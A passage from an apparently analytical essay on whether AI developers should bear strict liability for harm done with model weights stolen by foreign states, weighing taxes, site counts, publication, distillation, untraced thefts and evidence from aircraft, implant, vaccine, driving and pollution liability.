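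The same reasoning applies to precautions that a court would struggle to observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. For a developer, it might be how quickly staff investigate an unusual login, or whether they work around a security rule that slows them down. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to take these precautions even if nobody could prove in court that it had failed to.

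Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for better security. Shavell notes that under negligence firms will do too little safety research if the standard of care does not cover research. A developer that uses the best protection on sale has met that standard, even if it never tried to invent something better. A discovery that halved the chance of state theft would save the developer in the original example $2 billion on its two models under strict liability, but nothing in damages under negligence.

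## Which decisions the charge would change, and how large it should be

In the example, the developer chose only how many models to hold. Real developers also decide how capable to make a model, where to keep it and who gets a copy. Each of these decisions affects the chance that a state steals the model or the harm the state could then do, so a developer that must pay for the harm has a reason to reconsider all of them.

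### What a developer can do less of

The largest decision is whether to train a model at all. Not training it removes the risk, but the developer loses the earnings and users lose the benefits. Few developers would give up their best model to avoid that risk. In the example, the first model earns $6 billion and costs $2.1 billion in security and expected harm. The charge is more likely to affect the decision to train a second model that does much the same job, or an experimental version that a research team wants but doesn't need.

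A developer can also train the model but leave out some of its dangerous abilities. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI upgraded its Kimi model in October 2026, it limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Such a limit makes a stolen copy less useful to a thief, though it doesn't make the model harder to steal. If the developer keeps the relevant material out of training altogether, a thief has to teach the model the missing skill, which is harder than undoing its training to refuse. The model also becomes less useful to honest customers who defend networks, because they need much the same knowledge as attackers.

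Delay can help too. If the projects to build SL5 keep to their schedule, a model trained in 2029 could have much better protection than one trained now. Other countries may also have caught up by then, so a thief would gain less. But a developer that waits while its competitors carry on may lose most of the model's value.

The charge would also affect how many copies of the model the developer keeps. Every data centre that holds the weights is another place to attack, with its own staff and suppliers. If a state has a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing the model from any one site, and the developer runs it at four, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is just under 2 per cent, as in the example. Using only two sites cuts that chance to about 1 per cent, and the expected harm from $2 billion to $1 billion. The harm from a successful theft stays the same, since a state with one copy gains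 nothing from a second. With two sites, the developer can serve fewer customers, and some of them get slower answers. This arithmetic assumes that the four sites fail independently, and closing two would do little to reduce the risk if one stolen password opened all of them.

The number of people who can access the weights matters for a similar reason. Requiring staff to get permission before opening the weights is a matter of care. Putting 500 researchers on a model instead of 50 is a decision about scale. A court would hardly call it careless, but it gives a foreign intelligence service ten times as many people to bribe or threaten. The smaller team would take longer to finish its work.

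Keeping a model for longer also gives a thief more chances to steal it. A developer loses little by deleting an old model if nobody uses it, but customers may have built products on it, and researchers may want to compare it with later ones. A developer may also keep a powerful model unreleased for months for its own research, earning nothing from customers while the model is most valuable to a thief.

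Some copies leave the developer's buildings. Ramakrishnan cites a press report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed security, took the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. He also imagines a developer that lends an unreleased model to an outside tester, where a malicious employee steals it. A classified government network may be harder to break into than the developer's own, while a small testing firm's may be much easier.

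Refusing to share a model also has a drawback, since outside testers may find dangers that the developer missed. The public gets much of the benefit of that testing, so a developer that has to pay for thefts may share too little. The developer could ask anyone who receives a copy to pay for any theft from their site, which would give them a reason to guard it if they could afford to pay.

### Why a tax on training would miss most of these decisions

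A tax of $2 billion on each model trained would lead the developer to drop the third model, as strict liability would. But the developer would owe the same $2 billion whether it kept a model at two sites or four, and for one year or five.

Suppose that closing two of its four sites would cost the developer $0.3 billion in lost business and prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The closure is worth making, and a strictly liable developer would make it because it would come out $0.7 billion ahead. A developer that had paid the tax would keep all four sites, because closing two would cost it $0.3 billion and save it nothing.

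A government could tax sites, months of storage and staff with access separately, but it would have to estimate how much each adds to the risk and revise those estimates whenever developers changed their methods. Under strict liability the government doesn't need these estimates, because the developer weighs each decision itself. The developer's decisions can only be as good as its own estimates, though, and it may have little idea whether a new data centre adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk or a whole point.

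### Publishing the weights

Short of moving abroad, the simplest way for a developer to escape liability for theft is to publish the model's weights so that there is nothing left to steal, but the danger of misuse remains. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute calls that risk irreversible once a dangerous model's weights are public.

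The developer would lose $1.1 billion by keeping the third model in the example under strict liability for theft. It could delete the model and make nothing, or publish it, spend nothing on security and make perhaps $0.2 billion from consulting for companies that use it. Publishing is therefore the most profitable choice. A state that had a 2 per cent chance of getting the model would then be certain to get it, and the expected harm from that state would rise from $2 billion to $100 billion. Defenders would get the model too and could prevent some of the harm, but they would have to prevent 98 per cent of it to bring the figure back to $2 billion.

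Companies that sell access to their best models would lose too much by giving them away, so they would be most tempted to publish models that no longer earn much, which are usually less dangerous. Still, publishing is a real option in the United States. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The obvious remedy is to make developers liable for harm done with their models' weights, however the user got them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes in this direction by covering release as well as training.

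Ramakrishnan sees a problem that such a law would not remove. When someone uses a published model for a cyberattack, the victim may be unable to show which model it was, whereas the developer's records might show it if the attacker had used the developer's own servers. Publishing therefore makes harm harder to trace to the developer under either liability rule. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the risk that a court will find the decision to publish careless. Strict liability removes that deterrent because liability no longer depends on whether the developer was careless.

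Ramakrishnan's point is strongest where publication makes attacks much harder to trace but only slightly more common. If publishing cut the chance of tracing each harmful incident from 50 per cent to 10 per cent but made such incidents ten times as common, the developer would still pay twice as much as before.

### Copying through answers

A foreign competitor can also get many of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

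In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from those models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries, and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. The agencies say distillation made frontier models much quicker and cheaper to train.

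Some of the details may be unreliable. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

Liability for theft would not apply to this copying, because nobody takes the weights. A developer can make it harder by checking who its customers are, watching for unusual use and selling to fewer people. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the copies worse. Developers already have a commercial reason to do these things, because the copies compete with their products, but that reason does not include harm to strangers.

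Copying a model's answers, known as distillation, does not seem to yield everything that stolen weights would. AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could turn known software flaws into working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. If so, weight theft would still add a great deal in cyberattack, one of the most dangerous fields.

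### Charging only for the harm that theft adds

The developer should pay for the harm that the theft adds, which may be much less than the total harm the state does with the stolen model. If the state would have done the same damage with its own model, preventing the theft would not have reduced the harm.

Imagine a state uses the stolen model to do $100 billion of harm, spread evenly over the following year. Without the theft, it would have had an equally good model three months later and done the last $75 billion of harm anyway. The theft added $25 billion of harm by letting the state start three months early.

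In the example, with added harm of $25 billion and a 2 per cent chance of theft, the expected harm is $0.5 billion per model. The third model costs $0.6 billion in security and expected harm and earns $1 billion, so the developer should now hold it. The total for society is $8.2 billion with three models and $7.8 billion with two. A court that charged for the whole $100 billion would lead the developer to drop the third model, and society would lose $0.4 billion.

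The size of the charge therefore depends on how far behind the state is. For China, recent estimates range from about three months to about eight:

- CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested about two months. CAISI included tests that were not public, which are harder for a developer to prepare for.
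- The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a gap that has varied between four months and 14.
- Among models with published weights, whatever their country, Epoch AI measures an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla gets 4.4 months by comparing how long a task the models can complete.
- On 3 December 2026 the best published model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that an American model had reached its score 93 days earlier.

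America's AI lead over China seems to have narrowed during 2026. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months until July, when Kimi K3 appeared and beat a model that had been Anthropic's flagship a few weeks before. The gap could widen again, since Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

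In the example, the third model is worth holding if the state is less than about five and a half months behind, and estimates of that gap range from below this figure to above it.

| How far behind the state is | Harm the theft adds | Security plus expected harm | Is a model earning $1bn worth holding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $25bn | $0.6bn | Yes |
| 4 months | $33bn | $0.8bn | Yes |
| 7 months | $58bn | $1.3bn | No |
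| 8 months | $67bn | $1.4bn | No |

Other countries can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as China can, so a state with no AI industry of its own is only about three months behind on Raschka's measure, if it has the chips to run the model. This is one reason Banerjee doubts that other states would pay much for stolen weights.

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Stealing an unreleased model could give a state a larger gain over what it would otherwise have had, so the charge for that theft should be higher. The charge for stealing a model that anyone can match with a free download should be almost nothing. Strict liability for added harm would thus fall most heavily on developers' newest unreleased models and very lightly on their old ones, whereas a tax on storage would apply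 equally to both.

General scores may also mislead, because the harm depends on particular abilities. For cyberattacks, AISI found in mid-2026 that the best published models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It made that comparison before testing Kimi K3, and warned that published models might not match the big improvements American developers had made in April.

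The assumption that harm is spread evenly over the year is the weakest part of this calculation. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If hospitals and banks use those months to repair their software, an attack that would succeed today might fail three months from now. The theft would then be responsible for nearly all the harm, however short the lag. Banerjee suggests that a stolen model might also speed up the state's own AI research, which could keep the state ahead of where it would otherwise have been for much longer than three months. On the other hand, if the state would have carried out the same attack anyway, the theft only made it happen three months earlier.

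Charging for added harm creates two problems. First, a developer that lets competitors copy its model's answers helps them catch up, which makes a later theft less harmful and so reduces the damages it would owe. Second, if two developers hold equally good models, each could argue that the state would otherwise have stolen the other's model, so the theft added no harm. If courts accepted this argument, neither developer would be charged for a risk they create together. It would be better to compare the theft with what the state could have built or lawfully obtained, and ignore what else it might have stolen.

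### Thefts that nobody traces

A developer pays damages only if someone discovers the theft and connects it to the harm. Let q be the share of harmful thefts for which this happens. The developer then expects to pay q × p × h for each model instead of p × h, where h now means the harm the theft adds. If q is small, the charge is too small.

Suppose the state is so far behind that a theft adds the full $100 billion of harm. If victims can trace only a fifth of thefts, the developer expects to pay $0.4 billion per model instead of $2 billion. The third model then looks profitable again, so the developer holds it, although society would be $1.1 billion better off without it. In this example, strict liability no longer deters the developer from holding the third model once q, the share of thefts that victims can trace, falls below 45 per cent.

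The standard correction is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the share of thefts that are traced. If a fifth are traced, a court would award $500 billion for $100 billion of harm, and the expected payment would return to $2 billion per model. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily add to damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The multiplier also makes the award much more likely to exceed everything the developer owns.

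American courts award punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, such as malice or reckless indifference to other people's rights, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution would pay only for the actual harm. The law professor Calandrillo (2012) finds no justification for requiring outrageous conduct. He argues that the award should make up for the occasions on which the defendant escaped liability, even if its conduct was not egregious, and that very large awards based only on how offensive the conduct was can deter too much. Courts following current law would not apply the multiplier to a careful developer, so a legislature would have to provide for it.

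Estimating q is a harder problem. RAND's warning that most intrusions by skilled state groups go undiscovered for years suggests a low figure, but no one can count the thefts that remain secret. When q is low, a small error changes the multiplier a great deal. The multiplier should be 20 if the true share is 5 per cent, but 10 if it is 10 per cent. Using a multiplier therefore weakens the case that strict liability is simpler than a tax, because someone has to estimate q as well as measure the harm after the event.

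The chance of discovery also depends on what the thief does. Banerjee describes how a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase. If a state published the stolen model or sold access to it, the developer could enter the phrase and identify the model as its own. The passphrase would not help if the state ran the model on its own closed network to plan cyberattacks. A single multiplier would be too high for a theft followed by public release or sale, and too low for one followed by secret use. It could still be right on average, which is enough when a developer is deciding whether to hold a model, because the developer cannot know in advance how a thief would use it.

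### Reasons not to look

The developer has some control over q. It keeps the records that could show whether someone copied the weights, and it decides how hard to investigate.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages companies from gathering and disclosing evidence about the risks of their products. A company that investigates can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care, but its findings also create what he calls "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys", because they may help prove that the product caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger. He adds that regulators can demand tests and reports from makers of many other dangerous products, and that AI developers face no comparable regime.

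Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution at most. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove fault, so evidence of fault should hurt the company less. But juries may still award more against a company that knew of the danger, and evidence that the product caused the harm would hurt the company more, because causation would be enough to make it liable.

His argument applies especially to theft. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so it has less reason to hide a theft than it would under strict liability, where every discovery could lead to enormous damages. If damages were five times the harm, a developer whose poor records cut the chance of tracing a theft from a fifth to a tenth would save $1 billion in expected damages on each model.

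Liability encourages developers to watch for thefts in progress but discourages them from investigating past ones. Catching a thief who is still copying the weights prevents the harm, so a liable developer has good reason to buy alarms that do this. Once the thief has the weights, an investigation can no longer prevent the theft, and its findings may be used against the developer in court.

A developer that discovers a theft late can still help others by reporting it. Suppose a warning would let hospitals, banks and others protect themselves, reducing the harm from $100 billion to $60 billion. A developer that reports the theft pays $60 billion. If it stays silent and outsiders have a one in five chance of tracing the theft, it expects to pay only $20 billion in ordinary damages, so a developer that cares only about money would not report it.

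The law could change this by multiplying damages only for thefts that the developer failed to report. A developer that stayed silent would then expect to pay $100 billion, a fifth of $500 billion, while one that reported the theft would pay $60 billion. The developer would also have a reason to search for past thefts, because finding and reporting one would save it $40 billion. This works only if the developer can pay such sums and cannot lower q by destroying its records.

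Another answer is to require reports by law. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition covers the theft of weights only when it results in death or bodily injury. Another part covers disasters, such as an attack that does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer that discovered a theft before it caused harm might have nothing to report, although a warning would be most useful then. A better rule would require a report as soon as the developer had good reason to suspect a theft.

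Such a rule would still leave the developer free not to look for thefts. A legislature could also require developers to keep access records for several years and let outside investigators examine them. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers investigate their risks. That would work well for thefts, because an outside investigator does not have to pay the damages. Personal penalties for executives who hide a theft might also help, because the company could save tens of billions of dollars by staying silent, far more than an ordinary fine.

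A developer owes a tax on holding models whether or not anyone discovers a theft, so under the tax it gains nothing by keeping poor records. The tax did not have this advantage when the question was how many sites to use. If most thefts by states stay secret, a rough tax on each model and each site may come closer to the right charge than damages that developers hardly ever have to pay.

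## What liability did to activity in other industries

No developer has yet had to pay for harm done with stolen weights, so evidence on how firms respond to liability must come from industries that paid for other harms. A firm facing a new liability can do less of the risky activity, do it more safely, or restructure so that someone else is liable. Economists have found examples of each. Firms' responses seem to have depended a good deal on how much the activity mattered to them.

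### Light aircraft

American makers of light aircraft almost stopped production. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and conclude that the increase cut sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. Because every American maker faced the lawsuits at the same time, it is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuits from other causes of falling sales.

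Flying did not become safer as a result. People kept old planes in the air or flew homebuilt ones, which have more accidents. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000.

In 1994 Congress barred product-liability claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Until then, owners could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had ever built, and the average plane was over 24 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making light aircraft because of liability, soon resumed production. Piper returned in 1995 after a bankruptcy.

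The manufacturers' return is weaker evidence than it looks that liability had driven them out, because the 1994 act did little to reduce the cost of a new plane. For a new plane, it removed only claims at least 18 years away, and at 7 per cent interest a dollar due in 18 years costs about 30 cents today. Lawsuits over planes already sold would have continued whether or not the company built another, though they may still have mattered because they used up cash and could have frightened lenders. The American economy was also growing quickly in the late 1990s, which may have contributed to the return.

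A developer can delete an old model to end the risk that someone will steal it, whereas Cessna could not take back a plane it had sold in 1950. Liability should therefore affect how long developers keep their models more directly than it affected how many old planes stayed in use.

Helland and Tabarrok studied how the 1994 act affected people who lost the right to sue the manufacturers of planes over 18 years old. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it built 18 years earlier, so a change in accidents at that age should come from the plane's owner or pilot. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes over 18 with younger ones, before and after the act. Losing the right to sue cut the chance of an accident by about 11 per cent. The drop was nearly the same for planes that turned 18 after 1994. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*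 (2013) gives the final published estimate as 13.6 per cent.

Owners and pilots seem to have flown less and more carefully. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 per cent, and pilots flew much less at night. Average hours flown probably fell too, but that estimate is imprecise. All three figures come from a survey that covers only two years after the act.

Almost all of the estimated fall in accidents was in minor ones, which were only 12 per cent of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost completely. Helland and Tabarrok themselves think that fall is too large to believe. They found no measurable fall in major accidents, which casts doubt on their estimate that the act saved 58 lives a year.

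Still, the study somewhat supports the worry that people who expect compensation protect themselves less. Pilots decide when to fly and whether to have the plane inspected, so the finding is relevant to hospitals, banks and other organisations that can guard against an attack. It is much less relevant to the people who depend on those organisations.

### Suppliers who left the implant market

Suppliers of materials for medical implants faced lawsuits over a business that earned them almost nothing. In the 1980s DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained five cents' worth of it. The joints failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the process took ten years and cost over $40 million, according to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk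 chill innovation?*

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and several other large suppliers also left the market. To measure the effect on companies that needed the materials, Galasso and Luo compared the number of US patents for implants with the number for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had led to the lawsuits. After 1990, there were 36 per cent fewer implant patents than expected from the trend in other devices.

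Patents on implants and other devices had followed similar trends before 1990. American firms also cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy materials elsewhere. Both findings suggest that the fall in implant patents was due more to the loss of suppliers than to a general fear of implants. The suppliers' own research on polymers did not suffer.

Some companies may have moved their research from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the fall. Galasso and Luo attribute at most 17 per cent of the effect to such moves. They also estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not count any injuries patients avoided because the devices never existed.

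The paper uses a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose the material costs nothing to make and its value to buyers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging 1/2, and half the buyers pay it. An expected liability of *l* per unit sold raises the best price to (1 + *l*)/2 and cuts the share who buy to (1 − *l*)/2. With *l* at 0.4, for example, the price is 0.7 and 30 per cent buy. Once *l* reaches 1, the supplier cannot make a profit at any price, so it leaves. Since *l* includes legal fees and managers' time as well as damages, a supplier can have good reason to leave even if it wins every trial.

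Frontier models are OpenAI's and Anthropic's main business, so neither company is likely to give them up as DuPont gave up implants. Some companies that serve developers are in a position more like DuPont's. If courts made them liable too, a firm that rents data-centre space to hundreds of clients could lose far more from one stolen model than it would ever earn from the developer. The firms with the most to lose might then stop serving developers, leaving the work to firms with fewer assets and perhaps worse security. Galasso and Luo expect large suppliers to withdraw where harm is hard to predict and many customers are small firms likely to go bankrupt, and they name AI as a field where this could happen.

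Suppliers had sold to implant makers for 30 years, relying on legal doctrines that usually protected them, and left the market only after the lawsuits came. Galasso and Luo found one jaw-implant lawsuit against DuPont in 1988, 17 in 1989 and 135 in 1994. If AI developers also wait for large claims before they take liability seriously, a new rule may change little until the first disaster, which could be the one the rule was meant to prevent.

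### Whether liability slows invention

The fall in implant patents is unusual, because other studies have found that liability tends to increase invention. Viscusi and Moore (1993), whose work Galasso and Luo describe, found that among large American firms in the 1980s, those that spent more on liability insurance also did more research and development for their size. Liability may have given them a reason to design safer products. But firms that do more research may also need more insurance because their products are new, and a comparison between firms cannot easily separate the two explanations.

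A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patenting fell in American states that had made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice. They argue that this happened because doctors who face less liability have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that leading medical-device companies, both those sued and their competitors, introduced fewer new products in the categories where lawsuits occurred. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies patented as much as before. The lawsuits may not be the only cause, since a dangerous type of device could both attract lawsuits and lose customers.

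These companies could keep inventing while holding back products, because a heart valve that is patented but never sold cannot injure a patient. A frontier AI developer cannot separate research from the risk of liability so easily, because its experiments produce model weights that can be stolen. If it released fewer models but continued its research at full speed, it would still have most of what a state wants to steal.

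Childhood vaccines show how hard it can be to isolate the effect of liability. In 1986 Congress moved most claims for injuries from childhood vaccines to a compensation fund, so that manufacturers faced fewer lawsuits. Finkelstein (2004) studied this change together with two other policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines. According to Galasso and Luo, she linked the three policies to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies worked by raising demand, so the combined figure does not show how much of the increase came from the fund. Vaccines also protect people who never take them, so the harm to society from losing a manufacturer would exceed the manufacturer's lost profit.

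### Drivers who could no longer sue

Drivers have a strong reason to avoid accidents whatever the law, because they may die in one. Liability gives them another reason, but by 1975 sixteen American states had weakened it by adopting no-fault insurance. A driver's own insurer then pays for injuries regardless of who caused them, and victims can sue only if their injuries or costs are serious enough.

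Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from 1970 to 1998 to compare no-fault states with states that required insurance but kept ordinary negligence lawsuits. After controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes, they found that no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent.

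That figure is uncertain. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether no-fault raised deaths, lowered them or made no difference. Knowledge at Wharton reports another estimate, that deaths were 5.5 to 9.9 per cent higher under no-fault.

Even if the 6 per cent is right, it doesn't show that strict liability reduces activity, because these states replaced negligence with a weaker rule, not with strict liability. Cohen and Dehejia also measured deaths per person without testing whether people drove more, so the increase could reflect more driving, worse driving or both.

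The study suggests that liability can make people more careful even when they already have a great deal to lose. A developer that would lose heavily from a theft might likewise take more precautions if it also had to pay for the harm to strangers. The size of that effect can't be estimated from road deaths.

Insurance may weaken the effect of liability. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that traffic deaths rose by about 2 per cent for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. They argue that insured drivers take less care because they pay less for their accidents, and that insurers cannot watch them closely enough to prevent this. A developer's insurer would face the same difficulty if the developer kept the details of its security secret.

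### Moving the risk into small companies

Firms that handle hazardous materials have sometimes responded to liability by moving the dangerous work to another company. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a firm time to split off the work before anyone sues, so that a small company with few assets owes the damages.

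Ringleb and Wiggins link a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. The evidence is indirect. The United States also created a federal workplace-safety agency at about that time, and small companies may have entered for reasons other than avoiding paying damages.

Later papers examined whether strict liability reduced pollution. American states adopted it for hazardous waste at different times, and some did not adopt it. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used this variation to study accidental releases of pollution from 1987 to 1995. In a later version, Austin and Alberini (2001) found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, but only when they allowed for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule.

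That condition makes the result fragile, because states had many reasons for their choice. In Alberini and Austin's *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, these include the kind of waste a state had, the resources it had for cleanup, and its wish not to discourage business. Researchers can adjust for such reasons only if they have measured them well.

Small firms may have responded differently. In the published version, Alberini and Austin (2002) found that smaller firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability, which suggests they had specialised in riskier work. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so large firms may have passed dangerous work to existing small companies instead of setting up new ones.

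Training a frontier model is too expensive to hand to a small company. Ramakrishnan describes a handful of developers and their cloud-computing partners that together spend hundreds of billions of dollars. But a developer could transfer the weights to a subsidiary or contractor that owned little else, with far less effort than moving a chemical plant. This might not protect the developer, because a court could still hold it responsible.

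A law that held liable only whoever had the weights when they were stolen would encourage this kind of transfer. Making the model's developer liable as well would remove much of the advantage, at least while the developer could pay. It would also give the developer a reason to choose a contractor with good security, when it might otherwise choose one with few assets to lose.

### A thief who can choose another target

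None of these industries faced someone trying to cause the loss. A driver who stays home does not make other drivers more likely to hit a pedestrian, but if one developer forgoes a model, a state that wanted it may steal a similar one from a competitor.

Suppose two developers hold equally capable and equally well-guarded models, and a state has the staff for one serious attempt at theft this year. If one developer deletes its model, the state attacks the other, and the chance of a successful theft stays the same. Both developers would have to delete their models to remove the risk. If the remaining model is less capable or better protected, the deletion reduces the expected harm somewhat. Either way, the same reduction in activity may prevent less harm here than it would among drivers or polluters.

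Frontier developers also have no long record of losses to learn from. The aircraft in Helland and Tabarrok's data had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, enough for manufacturers and insurers to estimate the risk. Without such a record, a developer might treat the chance of theft as close to zero and change nothing, or might give up models that were well worth holding.

For the same reason, nobody is likely to be able to measure directly how much liability reduces thefts. Suppose there are 20 frontier models in the world, each with the 2 per cent yearly chance of theft used in the earlier examples. On average, one would be stolen every two and a half years. Cutting that rate by 11 per cent, as in the aircraft study, would prevent one theft about every 23 years.

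Researchers would learn more by watching what developers do. If a state such as California adopted strict liability, researchers could check whether developers there closed storage sites, deleted old models sooner or moved weights to contractors, and compare them with developers elsewhere. The implant and hazardous-waste studies give some reason to expect such changes but don't show how large they would be. The comparison would work only if developers disclosed where they kept their weights, and they have good security reasons not to do so publicly.

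## Whether courts could hold a careful developer liable

In 2026 two law professors disagreed about whether an AI developer that took every reasonable precaution could be liable for negligence. Gabriel Weil argues in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript from July of that year, that it could not. A court hearing a negligence claim looks for a safety measure the defendant should have added, and nobody can name one when a model does harm in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Weil concludes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in such cases (quoted in Ramakrishnan). He would therefore make developers strictly liable.

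Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates what courts can do. A court may find it negligent to do an activity at all if nobody can do it without an unreasonably large risk to others.

### Whether keeping a model can be negligent

Ramakrishnan relies partly on *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case in which a ball flew out of a cricket ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid wrote that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case about a diet drug. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use, even if it improves the warnings.

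Both cases help a victim less than they seem to. The cricket club won because balls reached the road so rarely that the risk was small. The "too harmful for anyone" test is also much harder to meet than the economic test, which compares the value of one more model with the harm it is expected to do. A model with millions of satisfied customers could fail the economic test and still be nothing like the drug in *Lance*.

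Ramakrishnan also argues, following a 1992 article by Stephen Gilles, that care and activity are often two descriptions of the same choice. Jurors are unlikely to separate them. California's standard jury instruction is based on what a reasonably careful person would have done and does not mention activity levels. Courts do excuse drivers who take the scenic route. Ramakrishnan attributes this partly to social norms, which accept the ordinary risks of driving but not those of releasing a dangerous AI system.

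Weil and Ramakrishnan were writing about how models behave and when to release them, so applying their views to theft is an inference. Suppose a state steals a model's weights from a developer that guarded them as well as anyone could, then uses the model to shut down hospitals. On Weil's view, injured patients could not win a negligence claim, because the developer missed no precaution. On Ramakrishnan's view, they could argue that the developer should never have trained the model, or should have deleted it, because it knew it could not keep the weights safe. The developer would struggle to deny knowing this, because Anthropic has already said publicly that no frontier developer can yet withstand the most capable states.

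A claim that the developer should have deleted the model would also make causation easier to prove. A developer accused of weak security can argue that the state would have got in anyway. That defense doesn't work here, because the state couldn't have stolen a deleted model, although the developer could still argue that the state would have stolen a competitor's.

In the earlier example of three models, a perfectly informed court could use this approach to get the developer to hold the right number. The third model earns $1 billion but costs $2.1 billion in security and expected harm, so holding it is unreasonable. The developer would be liable if it were stolen, and so would drop it. The other two models are worth their risk, so holding them is reasonable and the developer owes nothing if a state steals one. Society gains $4.8 billion, the same as under strict liability, but the developer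 makes $8.8 billion instead of $4.8 billion, and the victims bear the remaining $4 billion of expected harm.

But the court would need to know much more than it would under strict liability. It would have to estimate each model's value and how likely its theft had been, as well as the harm. If it put the yearly chance of theft at 0.5 per cent when the true figure was 2 per cent, it would conclude that the third model was worth $0.4 billion to society and excuse the developer for holding it.

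A judge might also dismiss the broadest version of the claim before a jury heard it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence or defer to legislators. A judge may prefer to let a legislature decide whether anyone should train frontier models. A narrower claim has a better chance. If a state stole an old model that no customer had used for a year, from a data centre the developer no longer needed, a jury could easily find the developer careless for keeping the copy there.

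Ramakrishnan is probably right that negligence can cover some decisions about whether or how much to engage in an activity, but Weil's conclusion still holds for a developer's best models. Those models are usually worth more than the harm they are expected to do, so even a court that weighed everything correctly would not find the developer negligent for keeping them, and people harmed by a stolen model would get no compensation.

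### How much care a court might demand

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, and Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Florida, inhaled it and died. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from their laboratories and that poor security had let someone take it. In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a laboratory handling such material owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to keep others from intercepting and spreading it. The court did not decide whether these laboratories had been careless.

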